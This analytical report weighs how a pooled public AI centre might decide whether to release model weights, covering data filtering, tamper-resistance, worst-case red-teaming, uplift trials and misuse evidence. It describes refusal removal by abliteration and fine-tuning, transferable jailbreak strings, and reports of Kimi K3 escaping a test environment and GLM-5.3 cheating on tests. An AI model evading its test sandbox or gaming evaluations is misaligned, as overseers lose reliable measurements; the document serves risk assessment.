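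Wrongly blocking a model is also easier to correct than wrongly releasing one, because the centres can reconsider a blocked model next month but nobody can take back published weights. This is a reason to require more than a simple majority for release when the possible harm is very large. However, reconsidering does not help when a member has a selfish reason to say no. The permanent members of the UN Security Council have often used their vetoes in ways that suited their national interests, and a government that wants to protect an AI company might similarly vote against releasing a free competitor.

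Bostrom and colleagues also question who should vote. People who thought a project was a bad idea may never have built the means to carry it out, so a vote among those able to act leaves out many sceptics. Similarly, the centres that can publish a dangerous model are the ones that thought it worth building. Giving some votes to outside scientists, or to countries that would bear the risk, would partly correct this.

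A voting rule doesn't restrain centres that can publish on their own, as CGIAR's largely autonomous centres generally can, or developers outside the network. If 20 other developers hold equally dangerous models and each has the same 5 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one publishes is 64 per cent even if the network never does. Without the network's veto, it would be 79 per cent. The veto is still worth having, but it reduces the risk much less than the calculation for ten isolated centres suggests.

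*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* rejects the general argument for caution, pointing to Harriet Tubman, Oskar Schindler and others who did great good by defying the people around them. It argues that fear of punishment and the desire to fit in already discourage people from acting alone, so a further rule against it would mainly slow progress. Bostrom and colleagues concede that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past. The objection is persuasive for most research, and a network should not make its centres vote on every paper. It is weaker for irreversible releases, and the critique also accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution.

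### Arguments for and against a pooled centre

The strongest economic argument for a pooled centre is that companies have little reason to pay for safety methods their competitors can use for free. Public money could fund these methods instead, but Ho and colleagues worry that a separate safety project might draw researchers away from the companies whose models most need safety work, and might not get enough access to those models. Governments could reduce both problems by funding researchers who work inside the companies for part of the year, or by making access a condition of public contracts. Risk compensation is harder to fix because better research does not change what the companies are competing for.

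The argument for wider access is the closest to CGIAR's purpose. A centre could offer medical or farming tools to people whom companies serve badly. Critics reply that attackers would get the same tools. Defenders of open release often answer that such capabilities will soon be cheap anyway. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. If that continues, the estimates support waiting as much as openness, because a centre that delays release by two or four years gives up only some of the benefit and avoids most of the marginal risk.

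Supporters also want a public alternative to a few powerful companies. A small centre with good tools could provide one without controlling anyone else, unlike a monopoly such as the proposed MAGIC facility. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compare three ways of governing AI. They note that an international monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than the alternatives, because inspectors would not have to watch many separate developers, but that it could erode national sovereignty. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that badly designed controls on computing power could centralise political power. A monopoly with divided voting rights would be less alarming than one under a single government, though a deadlocked vote could leave its managers in charge.

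The most practical objection is that a research centre would distract governments from binding rules. Politicians find it easiest to support a new laboratory to help their own region catch up, which the race models suggest could make things worse. Merging the leading companies and rival states into one careful project would help most, but is much harder to achieve. On this view, governments should first agree on what nobody may build, then create a body like the IAEA to check compliance. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose rules of this kind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, to halt dangerous advances in AI capability.

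Belfield proposes both an international AI agency and a joint development project led by the United States and its allies. Ho and colleagues suggest, more tentatively, that access to jointly developed AI could persuade states to accept rules. The bargain in *The IAEA Solution* gives some support to this argument, since a weaker state gains little from rules alone in exchange for giving up a technology. But the argument holds only if access depends on restraint, and Belfield's project would exclude the rivals whose restraint matters most.

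The objection is much weaker against a centre confined to safety work, which would cost far less than a frontier laboratory and would not add a competitor. An inspection body would also need reliable ways to tell whether a model was dangerous and how its developer had trained it, and no single company has much reason to pay to develop them.

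## Experiments on openly released AI models

Researchers have already developed early versions of the tests an inspection body would need. They have trained AI models without hazardous material, tried to remove the protections on others, and run controlled trials to see whether AI helps people with dangerous tasks. A centre that wanted to publish model weights as freely as CGIAR distributes seed could use this work to find out whether it can prevent dangerous uses.

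People who have a model's weights can remove safeguards that its developer added after training. Lasting protection therefore requires keeping the model from learning dangerous capabilities, or training it in a way that makes its safeguards much harder to remove.

### Leaving hazardous text out of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to prevent language models with 6.9 billion parameters from learning dangerous biology by filtering their training data. In the strictest version, they removed the 8 to 9 per cent of documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. They then tested the models on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the harder version of the test, the filtered models scored about the same as random guessing, while their scores on other subjects stayed about the same as without filtering.

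The researchers next tried to teach the models the missing biology. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (small updates to the weights) on about 300 million word fragments of relevant text. Protections added after training lasted less than a tenth as long.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attack of ten thousand steps takes less than $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. They expect suitable text to be harder to get than computing, because even the fairly harmless material they used came from a project that had cost more than $200,000. If they are right, filtering might stop a novice with a rented computer, but probably not a team that included biologists.

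Later studies tested filtering on a range of model sizes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and removed individual word fragments as well as whole documents. Maiwald and colleagues worked with protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text and can help biologists predict the effects of mutations.

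| Study | Size of models | What the researchers removed | Effect | Effort needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Text on weapons-related biology | Close to guessing on the harder test | Up to 10,000 steps, or less than $100 of computing |
| Rathi and Radford | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Medical text | The largest model handled medical text like an unfiltered one trained with a 7,000th of the computing power | About ten times that for a leading method of removing knowledge after training |
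| Maiwald and colleagues | 8 million to 3 billion | Virus proteins | Worse predictions for virus proteins, little change for others | About $47 to $79 of computing for the largest model |

Larger models lost more ability from filtering in both 2026 studies, and Maiwald and colleagues found that the lost ability was also harder to restore in larger models. This is encouraging, because a centre would want to release large models. But some open models now have about a trillion weights, more than a hundred times as many as any model in the table, and nobody knows whether the trend continues to that size.

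Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, though the researchers point out that someone who can find such a passage may not need the model. Adding another protection after training prevented this, but no combination of protections worked when testers both supplied passages and trained the models further.

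### Why filtering suits virology better than coding

Filtering works best on narrow, factual knowledge. A model learns particular laboratory findings from a fairly small number of documents, and without those documents it cannot easily work out the findings by reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that other researchers had less success filtering out toxic language because a model doesn't need specialist knowledge to insult someone.

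Hacking is harder to isolate, because people who repair software have to understand the same flaws as people who attack it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists this as an unsolved problem. A centre that removed everything about software flaws would probably publish a model that wrote insecure code.

General skills can also make up for missing knowledge. According to GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, AI agents can increasingly do some biological design work by running specialised programs. A model that knows little biology might therefore still be able to use a program with the biology built in. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by the American AI company Thinking Machines, raises the possibility that a capable model could work out what the filter had removed.

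Another approach is to keep the hazardous text and label it during training. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) reports that models that knew more about the dangerous subject were more precise about which questions to refuse. But anyone with the weights can remove refusals, so this method suits a model that stays behind an API. Maiwald and colleagues describe a technique that confines the hazardous knowledge to a small part of the weights during training, so the developer can cut that part out afterwards. A centre might then be able to publish the reduced model and keep the full one for vetted users.

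### Training a model to resist alteration

Many researchers have tried to build safeguards that still work after someone trains the model further. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls these methods promising but still at an early stage. Their developers often report that the safeguards withstand thousands of training steps. According to Casper and colleagues, the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

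Ordinary users can also weaken these safeguards by accident. A clinic that adapts a published model to its own notes, for example, might remove a protection without knowing it was there. O'Brien and colleagues found that further training on harmless material quickly undid the protection from one leading method but did not restore the biology knowledge their filter had removed.

Inventors and outsiders get different results, which is a good reason to pay for independent testing. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests and reports results for 21 open-weight models under nine kinds of attack. A pooled centre could do such testing for every AI developer, including those whose models it would never publish itself.

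### Developers' worst-case tests

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed a skilled attacker with at least a million dollars to spend on computing. They removed the model's tendency to refuse and trained one version for biology and another for hacking.

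In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether an altered model could reach the company's "High" danger level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

The researchers compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below "High". On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On outside tests, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a leading open model, with web access. The hacking version scored below o3 and could not complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI concluded that the model had not reached "High" and that its release would add little risk.

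These results are useful but could err in either direction. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same dangerous training, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss-120b added. But their training material was limited, and they did not try restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out, so a determined attacker might have got more from the model. OpenAI had roughly halved several sets of biological data, with no visible effect on the model's biology scores. This is weak evidence against filtering, because the model could still learn from the remaining half.

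Thinking Machines did similar testing on its open-weight model Inkling. It ran its own tests, invited four outside organisations to look for dangers, and trained versions that complied with harmful requests. It found no material risk beyond that of models people could already download. Few other developers have published such tests, and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that developers have no shared standards for deciding what to release. OpenAI and Thinking Machines were judging products they wanted to publish, and a centre whose donors were waiting for results would have a similar conflict of interest.

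### Trials with human participants

An AI model can do well on a biology test without being much help with laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the skills needed to produce a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

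Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, against five (6.6 per cent) in the other group. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent, but the difference could have been due to chance. When the researchers combined all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced people's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

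Written tests had suggested a larger effect. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of biology questions and computer work, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices without it.

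The laboratory trial is reassuring about what novices working alone could do with AI in mid-2025. It is weaker evidence of what a trained biologist, or a group with more money and time, could do. Developers have since replaced the models that Hong and colleagues tested. No ethical trial can measure how many people would try to cause harm, or whether they would succeed.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run for the UK AI Security Institute between September 2025 and January 2026. In the trial, 157 people attempted simulated cyberattacks, half of them with AI tools. Most of the differences between the two groups were too small to rule out chance, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and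 by 5 among people with technical skills. The AI tools refused requests from half of their users, which slowed them down. An altered open-weight model would not have refused, so the trial may understate how much such a model could help.

Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, and the person instructing it needed no hacking knowledge. People using the chatbots of August 2025 had failed at these challenges. However, this was not another controlled trial, and the simulated systems had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

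The UK AI Security Institute measures progress by the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can reliably complete. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate it grows almost sixfold in a year. By the time Aguirre and colleagues published their trial in May 2026, newer agents had already overtaken its main result. A centre would need quick automated tests for each release decision, and could use slower human trials to check whether models that score well on those tests actually help people.

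### Which results would justify release

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, proposes a release scheme. A developer would publish models in a green zone, restrict or stage access to those in a yellow zone, and suspend the release of those in a red zone. Z.AI staged the release of its GLM-5.3 model, giving vetted security partners access first and publishing the weights last.

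Tse and colleagues would judge each model by what a skilled and well-funded group could turn it into. They also want stricter limits for open weights than for an API. But they leave the boundaries between the zones to overall judgement, and a centre under pressure to publish would find that judgement hard to make.

The experiments suggest a more definite rule, under which the centre would set a danger limit for each kind of harm before training a model. One such limit might be that the model must not enable novices to complete a dangerous task they could not complete without it. Testers from outside the department that releases models would then build the most dangerous version they could, using as much money, expertise and specialist text as a serious attacker could obtain. They would also try to restore any knowledge the centre had filtered out, and filtering would count in the model's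 favour only if they failed. They would do the same with the best downloadable models and compare the results.

| Result for the most dangerous version | What the centre would do |
|---|---|
| Well below the limit | Publish the weights |
| Close to the limit, or the tests disagree | Offer API access to vetted users first, then test again |
| Above the limit, but no more dangerous than altered versions of downloadable models | Stage access, and publish only if outside testers agree that this would add almost no risk |
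| Above the limit and more dangerous than anything downloadable | Withhold the weights, and let vetted defenders use the model through an API if its safeguards hold there |

A fixed limit stops small marginal risks from adding up. Suppose the limit is 60 points on a test of dangerous skills and the best downloadable model scores 50. If each new release may score three points higher than the last, the fourth could score 62, which the fixed limit would not allow. Wallace and colleagues warn about this gradual rise.

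If the limit for publication had been OpenAI's "High" level, OpenAI's results would have supported publishing gpt-oss-120b, provided that outside testers confirmed them. A model that could guide a novice through RAND's harder hacking challenges would be a more difficult case. The centre would have to find out whether people could already download an equally capable model, and whether its own would be cheaper or easier to use. It should not publish just because a small human trial found no significant effect, since the laboratory trial could not rule out a doubling of success.

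The centre could retest withheld models every few months, in case defenders had fixed the weaknesses that the models could exploit. Any model it publishes should fall well below the limit, because attackers may later find better tools for getting dangerous work out of the same weights. Casper and colleagues also discuss a compromise in which the developer releases part of a model and keeps the rest on its own server, but researchers do not yet know how easily attackers could rebuild the missing part.

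Testing on this scale would strain the budget of a network like CGIAR. If 15 centres each published one model a year and each worst-case test cost $1 million, the total would be $15 million, more than the $9.3 million that CGIAR budgeted for all its independent advice and evaluation in 2026. The centres could save money by sharing one team of testers, but that team's mistakes could then affect the tests of every centre's models.

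## What has followed from releasing AI models openly

Developers have now released enough strong models openly to provide some evidence of what people actually do with published weights, in addition to laboratory tests of safeguards, which show what people could do. This evidence covers beneficial uses better than misuse, because researchers and programmers publish what they achieve with an open model, while someone who misuses a downloaded copy usually tells nobody.

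### The leading open models

As of early December 2026, the highest-scoring open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 4 November. It has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Amazon released Ergo, the strongest American open model, on 1 December. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, scored below both in the tests Amazon (2026) published with Ergo.

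All three trail the best closed models. Researchers measure the lag by finding the first closed model that scored at least as high as the open model and counting the days between the two. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that puts models from different years on one scale. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. Ergo scored 323, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 177 days before.

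Amazon's scores allow only a rough estimate of how far behind Mistral Large 4 was. It did worse on two coding tests than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April, so by December it was more than seven months behind at coding.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models have lagged closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The lag is longer for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model on Epoch's hacking index, Z.AI's GLM-5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

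### How far to trust the gap

Lags given in days are less precise than they look. Ergo scored only 14 points below K3.1 Pro on Raschka's index, but that difference adds 84 days to its lag. A slightly different set of tests could easily change either model's lag by weeks.

In June, Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend on one popular index and found that the gap would close on 3 December. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed just under five months throughout. The doubt was justified, since 3 December is also the date of Raschka's 93-day estimate.

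The gap between open and closed models barely shows on old tests, because every good model does well on them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, compares the open model GLM-5.2 with Anthropic's closed model Mythos Preview. On one set of school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Mythos Preview 99.5. On a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 and Mythos Preview 57.2.

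Developers can also train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles well-known tests. Amazon's results suggest that this matters a good deal.

| Model | DeepSWE, a widely used coding test | Amazon's private coding test | Terminal-Bench Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | 77.9 | 58.6 | 35.7 |
| Ergo (open) | 74.2 | 65.4 | 21.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 (open) | 59.1 | 39.4 | 3.1 |
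| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 71.3 | 85.3 | 61.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | 71.2 | 80.8 | 67.9 |

Two open models beat both closed ones on DeepSWE but trailed them by 15 to 27 points on tasks that Amazon had kept out of training. Amazon took those tasks from its own businesses, which may favour Ergo, but it had no obvious reason to favour Anthropic and OpenAI. Similarly, Z.AI had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private test.

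Moonshot's Kimi K3 cheated on a test by escaping from the test environment and going online to find the answers (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports similar behaviour by Z.AI's model. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. These reports suggest that the true gap in ability between open and private models is larger than the headline figures indicate.

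For misuse, however, the gap may be smaller than the measured one. When AISI and CAISI compared Kimi K3 with American closed models, they switched off the closed models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). An ordinary attacker cannot do that, but can remove the safeguards from a downloaded model. If a closed model refuses to help, a weaker open model may be the best tool the attacker can get.

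### Misuse that left a trace

Most public evidence of AI misuse comes from companies that run closed models. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's coding agent against about 30 organisations. Anthropic could see the requests and close the accounts. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own computers, the model's developer would have had nothing to report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also says that misuse of open-weight models is harder to prevent and trace because people can use them where nobody is monitoring.

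Investigators sometimes find misuse of open models, usually because the output or the attack software reveals it. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that searches for child abuse imagery, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images on one dark-web forum in a single month. It judged almost 3,000 of them criminal. Offenders could download everything they needed and make the images offline, so the charity could count only the images they posted.

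In 2025 Ukrainian officials and Google's threat analysts described malware that hackers linked to Russian military intelligence had used against Ukraine. The malware used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to write commands for collecting documents from infected computers. It sent the requests to a copy on Hugging Face, a public hosting site, and its code included the model's name. If the hackers had used a private server, analysts might never have learned which model wrote the commands. The commands were fairly ordinary, and the hackers could probably have written them without AI.

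Mistakes can also exaggerate misuse. In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had discovered ransomware that used one of OpenAI's open-weight models to write its attack code. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype built by researchers at New York University.

These cases show that criminals and state hackers use open models, but not how often. They also provide little evidence about the models of late 2026, which are far better at hacking. In the joint British and American tests, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with no defenders in one of ten attempts. The best closed models succeeded six or seven times out of ten.

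*Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a more realistic danger. Programmers often publish the fix for a security flaw before users receive the update, and the fix shows attackers where the flaw is. GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This demonstration does not establish that criminals have done the same.

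*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts, and concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers can do. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, but CAISI had already found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, never refused when asked to develop attacks step by step.

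### Gains for safety research

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights, which people outside the developer don't have for closed models. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues recorded the internal activity of 13 open models as they processed harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found one pattern that largely controlled refusal. Erasing it made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

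The discovery has been both beneficial and harmful. It explained why safety training is so fragile, but it also gave people a way to remove refusals with little compute. CAISI now lists this method, called abliteration, among the weaknesses of open-weight models.

Work on open models can also expose weaknesses in closed ones. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used the weights of small open models to compute strings of text that made the models obey harmful requests. Many of the same strings worked on ChatGPT and other closed products, whose developers could then look for a fix.

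The small models in that study were much weaker than ChatGPT, so researchers can learn a lot from models well behind the frontier. A public centre could therefore provide much of this benefit without publishing the weights of its best models. Some behaviour, such as recognising a test and acting differently during it, may appear only in stronger models, which the centre could let outside researchers study on its own computers.

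### Gains for defenders and poorer countries

Z.AI used GLM-5.3 to search 269 software projects and reported 2,436 flaws, some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners received the model two weeks before Z.AI published the weights. Two weeks is very little time to repair software that millions of people use.

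Anthropic had given access to Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before comparable models became widely available. Defence therefore does not always require open weights. But a restricted programme helps only those it admits, and it is unlikely to admit a small hospital or a volunteer programmer. An open model also lets a bank check its software without sending the code to another company.

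On hacking tasks that both models could reliably solve, AISI paid an estimated $0.28 per task for DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, and $12.50 for the closed Claude Opus 4.5. The lower price lets a defender with little money run many more checks, but attackers pay less too.

The clearest examples from poorer countries involve small models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes how farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis on the phone itself, with no signal. It also mentions a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for Māori, a language with too few speakers to attract most companies. Mozilla campaigns for open software and chose these examples to illustrate its argument, so they are much weaker evidence than the Green Revolution studies.

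Large models can be hard to access even when they are released openly. At half a byte per weight, K3.1 Pro would still take up 1.4 terabytes, and running it would need far more hardware than a clinic or farmers' cooperative owns, so these users would have to rent access from a hosting company. By contrast, a phone model that recognises cassava disease is easy to use offline and poses almost no danger, so the release most justified by helping poor people is also among the safest.

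### Marginal risk and its critics

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea of marginal risk into a method. An assessor first identifies a threat, then asks how serious it already is and how well existing defences work. The assessor next gathers evidence of what the open model adds, judges how easily people could defend against the addition, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had left out some of these steps.

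Lee's Firefox demonstration shows how the method works. Criminals could use it to attack users who have not yet received an update. Skilled hackers could already study published repairs by hand, and browser makers already defend against this by shipping updates quickly. The model makes this work faster and cheaper. Browser makers could respond by shipping updates even faster, though users who postpone them would remain exposed. Nobody has good figures on how many criminals were held back by a lack of skill, which is the main uncertainty.

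The method is a useful check on alarming demonstrations, but small additions can accumulate quickly when developers apply it one release at a time, as Moonshot's releases show. Moonshot removed hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training to avoid extending what freely available models could do. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent. A rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7 per cent, so by this measure Moonshot's release added very little.

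Moonshot's previous open model, published in July, had solved only 33.3 per cent. In about three months the company raised this to 81 per cent, and it could still truthfully say that it had stayed below the limit. The limit rises whenever one developer exceeds it.

The choice of comparison is also debatable. K3.1 Pro adds little compared with other downloadable models, but it may add a lot compared with closed models that refuse harmful requests and keep records. A developer who wants to publish has an obvious reason to prefer the first comparison. It is the right one for estimating what a single release changes, but a government deciding whether to permit open releases in general would need the second.

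### Six months of added exposure

Suppose a public centre publishes a model with a new hacking ability six months before any other open model would have had it, and open access to that ability causes $10 million of extra damage a month. The release adds $60 million of damage over those six months and nothing after that, because another open model would then have caused the same damage anyway. In general, the added harm is *h* × *L*, where *h* is the monthly harm and *L* is the number of months by which the centre is early.

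The same calculation applies to disasters. If open access brings a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each month, opening access six months earlier adds about 0.6 percentage points to the risk.

The harm rate is unlikely to be constant, and it will be highest in the first months if defenders are repairing software in the meantime. If damage were $30 million in the first month and fell by $5 million each month, the total over the six months would be $105 million. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. A centre that matched the best closed models and published at once would remove that time, which Barry estimates at six or seven months for hacking.

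If the centre's model trails other open models, *L* is zero and most of the added harm disappears. A little remains because the centre would bring in new users. People who distrust a Chinese company's model might download one from an international public body, and if this raised misuse by 5 per cent, it would add $0.5 million a month in harm. A health ministry might also check the model less carefully because it trusted the source. But the centre would reduce harm if its model had better safeguards and drew honest users away from a worse one.

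### If other developers stop publishing

The sum depends heavily on other developers, which the centre cannot control. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open-weight systems. If each has a 10 per cent chance in any month of publishing a model that matches the centre's, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^7, or 52 per cent a month, and the average wait is about 1.9 months. The table shows how the wait grows if some of them stop releasing models openly, still assuming damage of $10 million a month.

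| Other developers still publishing | Average wait for an equal open model | Added damage from the centre's release |
|---|---|---|
| Seven | 1.9 months | $19 million |
| Two | 5.3 months | $53 million |
| One | 10 months | $100 million |
| None | No end | $120 million a year |

The 10 per cent figure is only an illustration, and treating the seven developers as independent is optimistic, because export controls on advanced chips could slow them all at once. In July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and tighter enforcement would probably affect its Chinese rivals too.

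Companies also change their policies on open release. Epoch AI's records list Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an API, although both companies had released many earlier models openly. Amazon's December comparison includes an open version of Muse Spark, so Meta seems to have reversed its decision within months. According to Mozilla, the US government debated banning open weights in 2026 and decided against it. A later government could decide differently.

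Even if every company stopped releasing models openly tomorrow, people would still have their copies of K3.1 Pro, so the centre could keep publishing weaker models and add little risk. But if the centre was three months behind when the companies stopped, and kept improving at the same pace, it would catch up with K3.1 Pro after three months. Each new model it published after that would give attackers something they could not download anywhere else.

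A centre might promise in its founding documents to publish everything because it expects always to be behind, then find a few years later that it leads. A safer promise would be to publish whatever is no more dangerous than existing open models, and to repeat that comparison on the day of each release.

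## Public and pooled AI projects so far

Seven European governments are preparing to set up a shared AI laboratory and can still decide what it may publish. Other governments, universities and foundations already fund AI as a public good, mostly on a much smaller scale. Some have released models, while others lend computers or give grants.

### The European Future AI Initiative

Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris on 2 December 2026. The French presidency's press release, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes EFAI as a non-profit laboratory for research that takes too long for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities. The founders promise open science. They also want to keep AI talent in Europe and create new European technology companies.

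EFAI is to start with more than €1 billion. Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, among them the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. The participating countries plan to contribute 100 million GPU hours a year for five years on public computers. A GPU hour is one hour's use of one of the chips that do most AI calculations. But the governments have not yet decided how much each will contribute, according to Paperjam's *IA*. Operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

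EFAI appears to have grown out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission had meant to launch in early 2026. The initiative's early research priorities included AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, and world models, which predict how their surroundings will change (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*). In February its planners had not settled its funding, location or leadership.

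The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the think tank behind the €30–35 billion proposal for a European CERN for AI, discussed the earlier plan in its paper *Frontier AI initiative*. CFG expected the laboratory to do "security-sensitive and dual-use work", meaning research with both useful and harmful applications, and warned that it would attract spies and thieves. This is hard to reconcile with a general promise of open science. CFG also hoped that a non-profit would escape the commercial pressure to "release or perish". That is plausible for the first few years, but governments that have promised voters a European alternative to American and Chinese AI will want results for their money.

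### How far 100 million GPU hours would go

EFAI's yearly allocation of 100 million GPU hours is enough to run about 11,400 GPUs continuously. CFG's proposed centre would have about 35 times as many, with 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips containing two GPUs each.

The comparison is rough because the founders have not specified the chips, and an hour on a new chip can be worth several hours on an old one. Some of the computing time may come from machines that Europe has yet to build, such as LUMI-AI, a €388 million supercomputer planned for Finland. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* that six countries and EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, will pay for it, and that it will use AMD's chips.

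The funding gap is even wider. The private pledge is €160 million a year, while CFG's worked estimate is €31.5 billion over three years, or €10.5 billion a year, about 65 times as much. That estimate includes €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff over the three years, or €500,000 per person per year. At that rate, EFAI's private money would pay for about 320 people and leave nothing for equipment. EFAI would still be a large research laboratory, and it could do well in areas where ideas matter more than computing power.

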